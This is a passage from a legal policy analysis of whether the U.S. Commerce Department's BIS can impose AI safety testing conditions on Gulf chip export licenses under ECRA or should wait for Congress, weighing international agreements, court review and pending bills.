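The best objection is that the executive branch would be creating its own authority by signing a memorandum with a friendly government and then citing it as a reason to regulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the President could not turn a treaty obligation into domestic law without Congress. BIS would have a good reply on the question of purpose, because Congress itself made carrying out agreements a purpose of ECRA. But an agreement doesn't expand the power to attach conditions, so a duty that regulates a developer's work on other computers would be as doubtful as it is without one.

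Publishing the agreement would make the objection less persuasive, because Congress would at least know what BIS was relying on. Federal law already requires the State Department to send Congress binding international agreements and the more significant nonbinding ones, and to publish most of them.

An agreement can also do things that an amendment to ECRA can't. Saudi inspectors could enforce the duty inside the data center, and the duty would continue if the United States stopped requiring a license. A similar agreement with Italy or Kenya would make it harder for an operator to avoid the terms by moving there, even if no American license were involved.

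### Acting now or waiting for Congress

Bullock et al. considered a much larger system than the Gulf conditions. Under what they called "AI Oversight", the government would track and license both the hardware for frontier models and the creation of those models, and would license their release. Their short answer to whether existing law could support this system was "no". But they warned in 2024 that major legislation might be years away, and that near-term oversight would have to use existing powers. More than two years later, Congress still hasn't passed such a law.

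Later developments mostly strengthen their conclusion about a comprehensive system. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff decision made it riskier to build a large program on general words in an old statute, and Cremean argued in a 2025 article that even new AI export controls should be narrow. But the executive branch has kept acting without Congress, which is the subject of the Center for American Progress's 2026 article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

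Speed is the strongest reason to use existing law. BIS could put a condition in the Gulf license during a 90-day review. The Remote Access Security Act, a short bill with few opponents in the House, was introduced in April 2025 (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*) and was still pending 20 months later. By the time Congress acts on safety, the 20,000 chips may be running in Riyadh and BIS will have lost most of its leverage.

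BIS can also change its terms as tests improve, while Congress tends to write details into law that become outdated. For example, under the Senate's AI OVERWATCH text, BIS couldn't adjust the technical thresholds for chips until two years after it had helped deliver a strategy to Congress. Nvidia has typically released new designs faster than that.

BIS can write rules quickly, but the next administration can also withdraw them quickly, as happened to the 2024 reporting requirements and the AI Diffusion Rule. An operator that expects a safety condition to be withdrawn has little reason to build a testing program around it. A statute is harder to undo, and lenders can plan for it.

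Congress also has a stronger claim than BIS to decide how much testing the United States may require of the world's AI developers. This matters more under ECRA than under most laws, because courts can barely review what BIS does. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which it lifted before any court could rule, is an example of the risk. If the statute set clear limits, operators and developers would know what BIS may not ask for.

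The case for waiting for Congress is much stronger for a worldwide scheme than for the Gulf license. BIS has a reasonable legal basis for requiring weapons and cyberattack tests and reports of related incidents. A few licenses with those terms would show Congress what the tests cost and whether anyone learns from the reports. BIS could send the terms to the two committees 30 days before approving a license, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would require for China. It should wait for Congress to vote before adding general tests for deception or any limit based only on the size of a training run. If BIS included them now and a court struck them down, the ruling might also narrow its authority to require the weapons tests.
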